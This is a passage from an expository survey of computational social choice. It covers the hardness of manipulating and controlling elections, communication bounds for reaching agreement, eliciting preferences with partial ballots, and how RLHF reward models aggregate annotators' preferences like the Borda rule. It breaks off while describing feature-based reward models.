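Another option is to adopt the approximation as the official rule, so that its outcome is correct by definition. The case for this is good with Dodgson's rule, which has defects of its own. Duplicating every ballot can change the winner, and moving an alternative up on some ballots can make it lose. *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* (2010) discusses a polynomial-time substitute that has neither defect and still elects every Condorcet winner. The substitute's scores are within a factor of order m·log m of Dodgson's. *A O(log m), deterministic, polynomial-time computable approximation of Lewis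 Carroll's scoring rule* (2008) achieves a factor of order log m, and its scores are exact whenever Homan and Hemaspaandra's procedure gives exact scores. *Dodgson's Rule Approximations and Absurdity* argues that versions of the rule with fractional ballots are better than the original.

Replacing Kemeny's rule has a clearer drawback, because any substitute that sometimes gives a different result must give up at least one of equal treatment of alternatives, selection of Condorcet winners, and consistency.

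## Problems in which the number of people adds difficulty

Most of the evidence so far supports the claim that more voters add only counting work, but it mainly concerns computing an outcome from ballots already cast. Elections and other collective decisions raise other questions, such as how a group of allies should vote or whether any option is acceptable to everyone. Some of these get harder to answer as the number of people grows, even with only three alternatives.

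### Coalitions with unequal votes

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, implies that if a non-dictatorial rule can elect any of three or more alternatives, some voter will sometimes do better by submitting a false ranking. In *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang asked how hard it is to find such rankings. In their main problem, a coalition knows everyone else's ballots and wants to make an alternative p win. Each member has a weight and counts as that many identical voters, like a shareholder or a party in a parliament.

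Suppose 35 voters submit the ranking abp and 35 submit bap. Under the Borda rule, a and b have 105 points each and p has none. A coalition of four voters, with weights of 30, 24, 12 and 6, wants p to win. They should all rank p first, which gives p 144 points, but they still have to decide whom to rank second. Their second places add 72 points to a and b combined, and p wins only if neither rival gains more than 38. Since every weight is a multiple of 6, each rival must gain exactly 36. The members with weights 30 and 6 can rank a second while the other two rank b second, which leaves a and b with 141 points each.

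If the coalition instead has three members with weights of 30, 24 and 18, the total is still 72, but no subset adds up to 36. One rival gains at least 42 points and finishes with at least 147, so p cannot win.

The coalition therefore has to solve the NP-complete partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Conitzer and Sandholm show in *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates* how to turn any such list into a Borda election. For a list that adds up to 2K, each number k becomes a coalition member with weight 6k, and 6K − 1 outside voters cast each of the two ballots. If an equal split exists, p finishes with 24K points and each rival with 24K − 3. A longer list adds coalition members but no alternatives.

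With four alternatives, the Copeland rule can also force the coalition to find an equal split of its weight. Whatever the coalition does in Conitzer and Sandholm's election, p beats a and b, a and b both beat c, and c beats p. If either a or b beat the other, it would have as many wins as p, so p wins outright only if a and b tie. The voters outside the coalition are evenly divided between a and b, so the coalition has to divide its weight evenly too.

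The table gives the smallest number of alternatives at which the coalition's problem becomes NP-complete. Maximin scores an alternative by its support in its worst pairwise contest, and veto elects the alternative with the fewest last-place votes. Plurality with runoff holds a second round between the two alternatives with the most first-place votes.

| Rule | Making p win | Preventing h from winning |
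|---|---|---|
| Plurality | always easy | always easy |
| Borda, veto | 3 | always easy |
| Copeland, maximin | 4 | always easy |
| Single transferable vote, plurality with runoff | 3 | 3 |

A coalition that wants alternative p to win has an easy problem under plurality, because every member simply votes for p. The problem is also easy in a knockout tournament of pairwise votes if the coalition knows the bracket, but it becomes NP-complete with seven alternatives if the organisers draw the bracket at random after the vote.

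Under Borda, veto, Copeland and maximin, a coalition that only wants to stop h from winning can test each rival in turn. All members rank that rival first and h last, and if none of these m − 1 attempts works, the coalition cannot stop h. The organisers face the same problem when some ballots are outstanding, because h is certain to win only if the missing voters cannot prevent it. A company that uses the single transferable vote may therefore have no efficient way to tell whether it can stop collecting shareholders' ballots, even with three alternatives.

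Equal weights remove this difficulty when the number of alternatives, m, is fixed. If t coalition members have one vote each, they are interchangeable, so there are at most (t + 1)^(m!) combinations of votes to try. For three alternatives, that is a polynomial of degree six in t. In the Borda example, it is enough to decide how many members rank alternative a second, which leaves t + 1 possibilities.

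Even with unequal weights, the problem is hard only when the weights can be very large, as in the earlier problem of finding numbers that add up to a target. For a Borda coalition with 1,000 members and weights of up to 1,000, an algorithm can record every total that a subset could reach, using about a billion steps. The hardness proof relies on weights with many digits, which one person, one vote rules out. However, Conitzer and colleagues show that a similar difficulty can return when ordinary voters' ballots are uncertain and correlated. If a large bloc always votes the same way but nobody knows which way, it acts like a single voter with a large weight.

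These results show that more voters can add more than counting work, but they don't show this for aggregation. Computing the winner of a weighted Borda election only requires multiplying each ballot's points by its weight and adding the results. Conitzer and colleagues see the difficulty of the coalition's problem as an advantage because it may discourage strategic voting, though typical cases may still be easy.

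### Changing the list of alternatives

An organiser can also influence an election by changing the alternatives. In *Elections with Few Voters*, Chen, Faliszewski and colleagues give the example of a hiring committee with a few members and hundreds of applicants. The committee discards most applications before it votes, and a member who can predict the others' rankings might try to discard exactly those that would keep a favourite from winning.

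Deciding whether adding or deleting at most k alternatives can make a given alternative p win can be hard for very small electorates, even under rules whose winners are easy to compute. Both versions are NP-hard with ten voters under the Borda rule. Under the Copeland rule, adding is NP-hard with 20 voters and deleting is NP-hard with 26. Under maximin, adding is NP-hard with ten voters, but deleting takes polynomial time for any number of voters. The problem is easier under plurality, where deleting is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of voters, n, and adding is W[1]-hard in n but takes polynomial time for each fixed n. Preventing p from winning takes polynomial time or is fixed-parameter tractable in n under all of these rules.

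Making an alternative win by deleting others can be NP-hard even with one voter, if deleting one alternative also deletes others. For instance, a committee that rejects an applicant for having too few publications has to reject everyone with fewer. Suppose the only voter ranks a hundred alternatives above p, and deleting any of several alternatives ranked below p also deletes some of the hundred. Making p win with at most k deletions then requires choosing at most k of these groups that together include all hundred, which is the NP-hard set cover problem. Chen and colleagues prove that this kind of hardness arises under every rule that elects an alternative whenever all the voters rank it first.

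The organiser's difficulty comes from the number of alternatives, unlike the coalition's. With ten alternatives, an organiser can try all 1,024 subsets, and each requires only one more count, even with 8 billion voters. But a few hundred applicants form far too many subsets to try, even if only ten committee members vote.

### When every pair has to agree

Some collective decisions require people to reach agreement rather than just vote. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies how much communication this takes for a group of n agents, some human and some AI. The agents have M objectives, such as helpfulness and privacy (M is separate from the number of alternatives, m). Each objective has up to D possible states of the world, and a function f scores each state between 0 and 1.

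Each agent starts with private information about which state is true and a prior, the probabilities it would assign to the states without that information. The agents take turns announcing the score they expect. If one agent announces 0.9, that may rule out states another had considered possible, so the listener revises their own expectation and announces the new one. The agents agree when, for every objective and every pair of agents, the two expectations differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ.

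Nayebi proves that for some objectives and priors, every possible method of communication needs at least on the order of

M·n²·log(1/ε) bits.

No amount of computing power reduces this number. A thousand times as many people may therefore need a million times as much communication, which is much more than counting work. In the other direction, Nayebi gives a method that always reaches agreement within on the order of

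M·n²·D + M³·n⁷/(ε²δ²) messages.

The first term is the number of messages needed to reach a common prior. After that, the number of messages does not depend on the number of states, D. The n⁷ in the second term comes from cautious assumptions, including that messages travel around the agents in a ring and that the permitted probability of error must be divided among all the pairs. The lower bound grows only as n², so a better method might need far fewer messages.

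Nayebi proves a stronger lower bound for methods in which the agents first establish a common prior in a specified way and no single bit can change their beliefs too abruptly. These methods need at least M·n²·(D·ν + log(1/ε)) bits, where ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are. The bound multiplies a term that grows with the number of people by one that grows with the number of states, so both add to the difficulty.

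However, an election doesn't require every pair of voters to agree, because a central office can average their ratings. If each person rates a proposal on a scale of 100 levels, one rating takes 7 bits, and the office can collect ratings from 8 billion people in about 7 gigabytes. If every pair exchanged ratings instead, each person would have to send about 7 gigabytes. The n² bound is relevant when agreement is itself the goal, as for a jury that must return a unanimous verdict, but it doesn't apply to a central count.

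Nayebi's agents also disagree in a more limited way than voters do. They all use the same function f, and their expectations differ only because their information and priors differ. Two voters can agree on every fact about a tax policy and still rank it differently because they care about different things. Exchanging information might never resolve that disagreement, which is one reason for holding a vote.

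Communication takes far more computation when agents have limited computing power and must estimate each other's expectations by sampling. Nayebi calculates an upper bound for two such agents who already share a prior, have one objective and accept the loose tolerances ε = δ = ½. If their conversation must roughly resemble one between ideal reasoners, the bound on the number of basic operations has about 19 trillion digits. This is an upper limit for one method, so it doesn't show that two agents need that many operations. But Nayebi also proves that, even with two agents, every method of this sampling type can require a number of samples exponential in D, because the agents' priors may differ only on a very rare state, which random sampling will almost always miss.

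Nayebi mainly recommends reducing the number of objectives and concentrating on the states that matter most for safety, which would help even if the population stayed the same size.

### How many people represent the world

Developers often train AI models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score responses, and further training makes the AI model more likely to produce high-scoring ones. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this approach cannot be representative, robust and computationally tractable all at once, which they call an "alignment trilemma".

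They call a policy (the AI model's probabilities of giving each response) ε-representative if the estimate of its average value to the population is within ε of the true average. It is δ-robust if its average value stays above an acceptable minimum with probability at least 1 − δ under disturbances such as poisoned training data. Tractability means that the number of samples and the computing time are polynomial. For a population of n people and contexts of dimension d, they say that achieving both representativeness and robustness requires at least on the order of

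κ·2^d/(ε²·n·δ) operations,

where κ is another factor in the bound.

The population size n is in the denominator, so by this formula a larger population makes the task easier. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.001 and d = 50, the bound is about 10¹⁶·κ operations for a million people and 1.4 × 10¹²·κ for 8 billion. Adding ten dimensions to the context multiplies either figure by 1,024. If d stays fixed and the population grows without limit, the bound approaches zero, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that sufficiently large populations make the three goals incompatible. Taken at face value, the formula implies that the difficulty comes from the variety of contexts, not the number of people.

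Sahoo and colleagues say that the number of samples needed to optimise for everyone under the worst possible disturbance grows with the population. It is on the order of A·n/ε², where A is the number of disturbances and n is the number of people. This would make sense if developers had to learn each person's values separately under each disturbance. With 8 billion people and ε = 0.01, that is 8 × 10¹³ samples for a single disturbance, or 10,000 per person.

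Their definition of representativeness requires much less, because it only concerns an average. If each person's score for a policy lies between 0 and 1, about 26,500 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate the average to within 0.01 with 99 percent probability, whatever the size of the population. About 95,600 are enough for a million policies at once, if each person can score every policy.

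Sahoo and colleagues also state that true global representation requires 10⁷ to 10⁸ samples, whereas developers currently collect 10³ to 10⁴. They do not derive the larger figure, and it matches neither the 8 × 10¹³ from their own expression nor the 26,500 from sampling theory. It would be reasonable if developers wanted a separate estimate of this accuracy for each of many cultural groups, since 10⁷ to 10⁸ people would be enough for roughly 400 to 3,800 groups. The required number would then grow with the number of groups, whether each had a million or a hundred million members.

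This goal may be closer to what most people mean by representation, since an accurate global average can hide the views of a small minority. In Sahoo and colleagues' example, raters in San Francisco find a direct answer helpful while raters in Tokyo find the same answer rude. An accurate average of their ratings could fail to describe either city. Sampling more raters would measure the disagreement more precisely but wouldn't resolve it.

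Sahoo and colleagues' own estimates also suggest that current practice suffers more from who the annotators are than from how few there are. They put the representation error across cultures at more than 0.3 to 0.5 with around a thousand annotators, most of them from Western, educated and rich societies. A random sample of a thousand people would have an error of only about 0.05. Most of the difference must therefore come from bias in who was recruited, which recruiting more annotators in the same way would not correct.

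Sahoo and colleagues describe their complexity arguments as sketches based on worst-case reasoning, and acknowledge that these arguments may overstate the difficulty in particular settings. The paper makes a good case that current annotators are unrepresentative, but it gives little support for the idea that population size makes aggregation intractable.

### An outcome that nobody rejects

Sampling works for averages and majorities because they can be estimated without asking any particular person. This is no longer true when everyone must accept the outcome. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, study this requirement for decisions such as whether to release an AI system when every stakeholder has a veto. The outcome can be a lottery over m alternatives, such as sending 90 percent of requests to a powerful but risky model and 10 percent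 to a safer one.

Each person assigns every alternative a value between 0 and 1 and accepts a lottery if its expected value reaches their personal minimum. Choo and colleagues give this example with three people:

| | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Person 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Person 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

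Person 2 rejects a, person 3 rejects b and person 1 rejects c, so no single alternative is acceptable to everyone. But a lottery that picks a with probability 0.25, b with 0.60 and c with 0.15 gives the three people expected values of 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32, so they all accept it.

Each person contributes one linear constraint on the probabilities. If the organisers know all the constraints, a linear program finds an acceptable lottery, or shows that none exists, in time polynomial in both n and m. Learning the constraints is harder, because the organisers can only propose a lottery to a person and hear yes or no.

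Learning one person's constraint takes on the order of m·log(1/ε) questions, where ε is now the precision of the values and minimums. The organisers first ask about each alternative on its own. They then take one alternative the person rejects and one the person accepts, and search for the mixture of the two at which the answer changes. A few such mixtures determine the whole constraint.

To avoid doing this for everyone, the organisers can propose a lottery that satisfies the constraints they know and ask the remaining people about it one by one. When somebody refuses, they learn that person's constraint and make a new proposal. Choo and colleagues prove the following bounds, leaving out constant factors:

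| | Number of yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|
| Deterministic method, at most | n² + n·m·log(1/ε) |
| Randomised method, expected number at most | n·m·log n + min(n, m³·log n)·m·log(1/ε) |
| Any method, at least (when n is larger than m) | n − m + (m − 1)·log(1/ε) |

The n² arises because every new proposal may have to go back to almost everyone. The randomised method learns the constraints of a small random group, puts a proposal to the whole population, and makes those who refuse it more likely to be in the next group. With ten alternatives and 8 billion people, again ignoring constants, it would learn the constraints of only about 23,000 people but put about 230 proposals to everyone on earth.

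The lower bound means that any method must ask nearly everybody in the worst case. Even after 8 billion people accept a lottery, one more person may reject it. This is the clearest case in which a larger population makes a collective decision harder, though the extra work is asking people rather than computing.

A negative answer can be much easier to confirm. If no lottery is acceptable to everyone, some group of at most m people has conflicting constraints. With two alternatives, one person may want a to have a probability of at least 0.6 and another may want the same for b. Their constraints make unanimity impossible, however many other people there are. The organisers may not know in advance who is in such a group, but Choo and colleagues show that a good guess about which stakeholders are the most demanding reduces the number of questions.

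Because one person can block every lottery, the organisers of a large vote might look for the lottery that the most people accept. Choo and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard even when all the constraints are known. Their proof starts from the problem of finding k mutually connected vertices in a graph, and turns each vertex into an alternative. Some people accept a lottery only if a particular vertex has a probability of at most 1/k, and others only if it has at least 1/k. For each edge, one person accepts only if the probabilities of its two endpoints add up to at least 2/k. A lottery spread evenly over k mutually connected vertices satisfies the most people.

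This proof works only with many alternatives. If the number of alternatives, m, is fixed, n linear constraints divide the possible lotteries into at most on the order of n^(m−1) regions, and an algorithm can check them all in polynomial time. With three alternatives, that is about a million regions for 1,000 people but 6.4 × 10¹⁹ for 8 billion, so a large population makes this search impractical even with few alternatives. Sampling again helps if an approximate answer is acceptable. About 26,500 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate the share of the world that accepts a given lottery to within one percentage point, although no sample can establish that the share is exactly 100 percent.

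## When there are too many alternatives to list

Some voting rules become slow to compute as the number of alternatives grows. Plurality and Borda avoid this problem because they take only about n·m steps, but they don't help when there are too many alternatives for anyone to read through, let alone rank.

Suppose a town has to decide 30 yes-or-no issues, and each alternative is a package that settles all of them. There are 2³⁰ packages, or about 1.07 billion. A voter who looked at one package per second would need 34 years to see them all, and a full ranking would take up about 3.8 gigabytes. The difficulty lies in producing the ballots, since a computer that performs a billion steps a second could add up the Borda points from 1,000 such rankings in about 18 minutes.

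There are far more possible texts than packages. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ strings of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁴⁰⁰ made sense, 10¹⁰⁰ would remain, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No computer could store a score for each one, so a rule that takes n·m steps is as impractical here as one that takes 2^m.

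Whether a rule counts as efficient therefore depends on how the input describes the alternatives. A short list of p yes-or-no issues stands for 2^p packages, so Borda's n·2^p steps are exponential in the number of issues. Grouping identical ballots similarly shortens the description of the voters, but it made almost no natural election problem harder, whereas shortening the description of the alternatives causes much more difficulty.

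### Voting on each issue separately

The usual solution is to hold a separate majority vote on each issue. Lang and Xia (2016), in *Voting in Combinatorial Domains*, call this simultaneous voting. With 30 issues, each voter answers 30 questions instead of ranking a billion packages. Counting the votes takes about n·p steps for n voters and p issues. California used this method in November 2012, when voters decided 11 propositions, which can be combined into 2,048 packages.

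When each project is decided by a separate majority vote, the winning package may be one that nobody chose. Suppose a town has three voters and three possible building projects, and 110 means building the first two but not the third. The voters' favourite packages are 110, 101 and 011. Each project has the support of two voters, so the town builds all three, although nobody chose 111.

If the town can afford any two projects but would go bankrupt with three, all three voters may rank this outcome, 111, last, below building nothing. Better software could not prevent this, because a method that uses only the total for each project cannot tell this election from one in which two voters chose 111 and the third chose 000. Each project would again have two votes out of three, but 111 would be the favourite of a majority.

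Simultaneous voting works better when preferences are separable, meaning that what a voter wants on one issue does not depend on the result of any other. It then elects a Condorcet winner whenever there is one. But everyone may still prefer a different package. In an example that Lang and Xia take from Özkal-Sanver and Sanver, three voters have these priorities:

| | Most important | Second | Least important |
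|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes on issue 3 | yes on issue 2 | yes on issue 1 |
| Voter 2 | no on issue 2 | no on issue 3 | yes on issue 1 |
| Voter 3 | no on issue 1 | yes on issue 2 | no on issue 3 |

Majorities vote yes on issues 1 and 2 and no on issue 3. Every voter wins on two issues but loses on the one they care about most. All three would prefer the opposite package, 001. According to Lang and Xia, Benoît and Kornhauser proved that with three or more issues, deciding each issue separately can produce such an outcome unless one voter decides everything.

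Separable preferences are also rare. Two of the California propositions would each have raised taxes for education, and a voter could easily have wanted one tax rise but not both.

### Voting on whole packages

Voters could instead rank the packages, which Lang and Xia consider feasible for up to four or five yes-or-no issues (16 or 32 packages). With more issues, voters could each name just their favourite package, but the votes may then be spread too thinly. In an example from *Computational aspects of voting* (Lang 2010), five voters choose among 64 packages, and five packages get one vote each while the other 59 get none. With 30 issues, even 8 billion voters would cast an average of about seven votes per package.

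A shortlist of packages would solve this problem, but it would give a lot of power to whoever draws it up, whether an official or a language model.

### Voting in sequence

Another option is to decide the issues one at a time and announce each result before the next vote. Lang's example has five voters and two issues, whether to build a swimming pool and whether to build a tennis court. Their rankings are as follows:

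| | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two voters | pool only | court only | neither | both |
| Two voters | court only | pool only | neither | both |
| One voter | both | pool only | court only | neither |

If everyone votes for what their favourite package contains, simultaneous voting approves both projects by three votes to two, which is the worst result for four of the five voters. If the town votes on the pool first, the pool passes by three to two. Four voters then vote against the court because they know there will be a pool, so the town gets only the pool. If the town votes on the court first, it gets only the court. Sequential voting therefore avoids approving both projects here, but whoever sets the order decides which one the town gets.

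A voter's choice in the first round also depends on a guess about the second. Voters don't need to guess if the issues can be ordered so that nobody's preference on an issue depends on later ones. For a shared meal, people may be able to choose the main course without knowing the wine, and then choose the wine to match. This assumption is much weaker than separability, though Lang notes that the share of possible profiles that satisfy it is still exponentially small. When it holds, sequential voting on 30 issues requires only 30 answers from each voter, although in 30 separate rounds.

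When no such order exists, voters who know one another's preferences may vote strategically. Xia, Conitzer and Lang, in *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*, model this as a game in which perfectly rational voters look ahead to later rounds. Lang and Xia report that with 30 yes-or-no issues and at least 1,801 voters, the winning package can be among the 17 worst for every voter. In that case, every voter would prefer all but fewer than 500 of the 1.07 billion possible packages to the winner. This is a worst case and doesn't show that such results are common.

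### Preferences written as rules

Voters can also state their preferences as conditional rules, such as "I prefer fish to beef; with fish I prefer white wine, and with beef I prefer red". A conditional preference network, or CP-net, is a set of such rules, organized into one table per issue. Each table gives the voter's preference on that issue for every combination of choices on the other issues it depends on. Each rule assumes that everything else stays the same. The rules in the example imply a full ranking, from best to worst: fish with white, fish with red, beef with red, and beef with white.

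If each of 30 issues depends on at most two others, a voter fills in at most 120 lines. An issue that depends on all 29 others would need 537 million lines by itself, so the method saves effort only when each issue depends on few others. The rules may also leave some comparisons open. Someone who always prefers fish to beef and white wine to red has not said whether fish with red is better than beef with white.

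One way to combine the voters' rules is to take a majority vote on each line. For the pool and the court, the majority prefers to build each project exactly when the other is not built. "Pool only" and "court only" both beat every package that differs from them on one issue, so there are two winners. Other elections have no winner. If the rules contain circular dependencies, deciding whether they imply that one package is better than another is PSPACE-complete, and so at least as hard as every problem in NP.

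Short descriptions can also make an easy voting rule hard. Suppose each voter approves the top quarter of all packages. If the packages are listed, the winner is easy to find by counting approvals. Now suppose instead that each voter has a most important issue, then a second most important one, and so on, with later priorities possibly depending on earlier choices. A package is in the voter's top quarter exactly when it has the value they want on their first two issues. In an example from Lang and Xia, three voters have these conditions:

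- no on issue 1 and no on issue 2
- no on issue 1 and yes on issue 2
- yes on issue 2 and yes on issue 3

Package 011 wins because it meets two of the three conditions and no package meets all three. In general, finding the package that meets the most conditions is NP-hard in the number of issues, although Lang and Xia point out that efficient solvers exist for this kind of problem.

Lang concludes that organisers must either make strong assumptions about preferences or accept heavy demands on communication and computing. Texts are particularly difficult. One could treat a 100-token answer as 100 issues, each with 100,000 possible values. Voting on each position separately could combine the first word of one answer with the second word of another and produce nonsense. Voting on the tokens in order would require 100 rounds, and whether a voter likes the next word often depends on how the sentence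 will end.

### What a voter's partial view cannot reveal

Organisers can also show each voter only a few alternatives and try to work out the overall winner from the answers. Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz (2024), in *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes*, studied when this is possible. In their model, a query selects t of the m alternatives and returns the exact share of the population that holds each possible ranking of those t. A real survey provides less information because it reaches only some voters, so their impossibility results apply to real surveys too.

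They prove that if t is smaller than m, no method can guarantee finding a plurality winner with a probability above 1/m, which is the chance of guessing correctly. Three small elections show why this holds for queries about two out of three alternatives:

| Ballots | Plurality winner |
|---|---|
| abc, acb, bca, cba | a |
| bac, bca, acb, cab | b |
| cab, cba, abc, bac | c |

Each election consists of two ballots and their reverses, so every pair of alternatives is tied two to two. Every query therefore has the same answer in all three elections, although the winners differ.

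For longer lists, Halpern and colleagues use a construction in which a and b are always adjacent. Each of the other alternatives is equally likely to be above or below the pair. a comes before b if the number above is even, and after b if it is odd. A query that leaves out a or b cannot reveal their order. A query that leaves out some other alternative c cannot reveal whether the number above is even or odd, because c is as likely to be above the pair as below it. All queries therefore have the same answers as they would if a and b swapped places. But only a ever comes first, which happens when nothing is above the pair.

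Even if everyone on earth ranked every possible set of 999 alternatives out of 1,000, the organisers might still be unable to identify the plurality winner. More queries or computing power wouldn't help, because the answers don't contain the necessary information. Halpern and colleagues prove the same result for the single transferable vote, which counts first-place votes in every round.

These are worst-case results. If all voters have the same favourite, comparing pairs of alternatives is enough to find it. The results also do not apply when voters can look through the whole list and name their favourite, which may be reasonable with 30 candidates but not with a billion packages.

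### Which rules work with small queries

Queries about pairs are enough to compute Borda scores, because an alternative's score equals its total support across all its pairwise contests. They are also enough for any other rule that uses only the pairwise table, including Copeland and Kemeny.

More generally, organisers can show voters every set of t alternatives and award each alternative points for its place within the set. Halpern and colleagues prove that the scoring rules produced this way are the only ones that can be computed from queries of size t. Under any other scoring rule, no method can guarantee a better than 1/m chance of picking the winner.

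An organiser who counts first places within small sets is using a rule much closer to Borda than to plurality, because alternatives below a voter's favourite can also score points. With four alternatives shown three at a time, a voter's favourite comes first in three sets and their second choice comes first in one, so the points are 3, 1, 0 and 0. With 100 alternatives shown ten at a time, a second place on the full ballot is worth 91 percent as much as a first place.

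The table compares how many alternatives a query has to cover with how hard it is to compute the result from complete information.

| Rule | Smallest sufficient query | Computing the result |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | all m alternatives | polynomial time |
| Single transferable vote | all m alternatives | polynomial time with a fixed tie-break |
| Borda, Copeland | 2 alternatives | polynomial time |
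| Kemeny | 2 alternatives | NP-hard |

Kemeny is among the hardest of these rules to compute, but the information it needs is among the easiest to get from voters. The reverse is true of plurality. Faster algorithms would help with Kemeny, but for plurality the organisers would have to change the questions they ask voters or use a different rule.

### How many queries are needed

Even when small queries are sufficient, organisers may need many of them. Halpern and colleagues prove that to be certain of finding a Borda winner, the queries must together cover every pair of alternatives. With 1,000 alternatives there are 499,500 pairs, and a query about ten alternatives covers 45 pairs, so at least 11,100 queries are necessary. Choosing queries at random does not avoid this, because half that number gives at most about a 50 percent chance of success in the worst case. For the 1.07 billion packages,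 the minimum is about 10¹⁶ queries.

Finding a Condorcet winner takes far fewer pairwise votes than comparing every pair of alternatives. Halpern and colleagues describe a method by Procaccia that starts with a knockout tournament of pairwise votes. A Condorcet winner would win every vote, so only the tournament's champion can be one. The champion is then compared with each alternative it has not yet met, and if it loses any of these votes, there is no Condorcet winner. With 1,000 alternatives, the method takes at most 1,989 pairwise votes.

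The large number for Borda comes from elections that are almost tied. If there is a clear winner, organisers can estimate each alternative's score by asking random voters to compare it with random opponents. Suppose there are 1,000 alternatives and the winner's average share of these comparisons is at least five percentage points above any other alternative's. By a standard inequality, about 9,800 comparisons per alternative are enough to find the winner with 99 percent probability. The total is 9.8 million comparisons, which is a lot but not impossible.

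However, the total now grows slightly faster than the number of alternatives. The Borda sample size described earlier grew only with the logarithm of m, because each sampled voter ranked the whole list. If each voter sees only ten alternatives, it takes 100,000 voters to show each of a million alternatives to just one person.

### Choosing comments that represent a population

Online consultations already work with partial ballots. On the platform Polis, participants write comments and vote to agree or disagree with other people's. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) reports that a Polis discussion about ride-sharing in Taiwan produced 197 comments, and the average participant voted on about 11 of them.

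The organisers may want a short list of k comments that represents the participants. Listing the most popular comments can leave nearly half of them unrepresented, because if 51 percent agree with one set of comments and 49 percent with another, the whole list may come from the first set. Halpern and colleagues require justified representation, which means that whenever at least one kth of the voters all approve the same comment, at least one of those voters must approve something on the list.

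This can be hard if the organisers fix all their queries in advance. Suppose the list has two places, half the voters approve only comment x, and the other half approve only y and z. The list must include x, but all three comments have 50 percent support. Only a query that includes two of them together can show that y and z share supporters and x does not. The organisers do not know in advance which three comments matter, so their queries must cover a large share of all pairs, and the number of queries grows in proportion to m². For some longer lists, Halpern and colleagues prove that the number grows at least as fast as m¹¹. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 10²⁵ for 197 comments.

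An adaptive method, which chooses each query based on earlier answers, needs far fewer queries. It keeps a provisional list of comments and shows it to new voters along with some other comments. It swaps in one of the other comments if doing so sufficiently improves a score that gives less weight to each additional comment on the list that the same voter approves. If each query goes to a single voter, the method needs at most on the order of m·k⁶·log k·log m voters. For a fixed list length k, this grows only slightly faster than the number of comments, m.

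The constants are still large. For 197 comments, a list of five, 20 comments per voter and a 1 percent chance of failure, the bound is about 4.7 billion voters. A weaker guarantee that protects only groups twice as large reduces the bound to about 14 million.

Much smaller numbers were often enough in tests. Halpern and colleagues used 13 Polis datasets with 87 to 1,000 voters and up to 1,719 comments, and showed each simulated voter 20 comments. An improved version of the method met a sufficient condition for justified representation in 83 percent of cases, compared with 62 percent for choosing the most approved comments with access to every vote. The researchers had to fill in missing votes with a statistical model, so the results depend partly on how well that model predicts opinions.

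The adaptive method has its own drawbacks. Early voters influence what later ones see, and comments that arrive late may not get enough votes for the guarantee to cover them.

With 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts, it is impossible to show each one to even one person. An unseen text might be better than all the others, and no number of votes on other texts can rule this out without an assumption about how opinions carry over between texts. A learned score that also applies to responses nobody has rated relies on such an assumption.

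## Reward models and policies as votes over unlimited responses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback already combines people's preferences over more responses than anyone could list. The reward model learns to score responses from annotators' choices between pairs of them. When annotators disagree, the scores determine whose preferences prevail, so fitting the scores amounts to applying a voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on which rule this is and how well it works.

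### Why fitted scores follow the Borda rule

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model. If responses x and y have scores r(x) and r(y), an annotator chooses x over y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable.

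Suppose there are only m responses, each with a score of its own, and annotators compare every pair equally often. Let P(x, y) be the share of annotators who prefer x to y. The best scores minimise

−(the sum of P(x, y)·ln σ(r(x) − r(y)) over all ordered pairs).

At the minimum, a tiny change in r(x) makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to r(x) is zero. This gives one equation for each response x:

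the sum of σ(r(x) − r(y)) over all other y = the sum of P(x, y) over all other y.

The right-hand side is the Borda score of x divided by the number of annotators, and the left-hand side is the model's prediction of that quantity. Adding ½ to both sides, to count x against itself, turns the left-hand side into an increasing function of r(x) that is the same for every response. A response therefore has a higher fitted score exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

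For example, the ballots abc, abc, bca and cab give a, b and c Borda scores of 5, 4 and 3. The fitted scores are about 0.34, 0 and −0.34, so the model predicts that a beats b 58.5 percent of the time and c 66.5 percent. The true shares are 75 and 50 percent. Both predictions are wrong, but their average matches the true average of 62.5 percent.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Standard methods find the best scores quickly because the function they minimise is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's answer before fitting, which turns the rule into Copeland's. That rule is also easy to compute, so current training does not depend on any of the NP-hard rules.

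The Borda rule favours responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate, and critics say this rewards blandness. Further training can magnify the effect. In the ideal case, it multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A penalty for moving away from the original policy limits these factors, and without it the AI model would always give the Borda winner.

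### Scores for responses nobody has rated

Nobody could fit a separate score for each of 10⁵⁰⁰ texts. A reward model instead computes scores from features of the response. In the simplest design, a language model turns the prompt and response into a list of d numbers, φ₁ to φ_d, and the score is a weighted sum:

r = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ_dφ_d.

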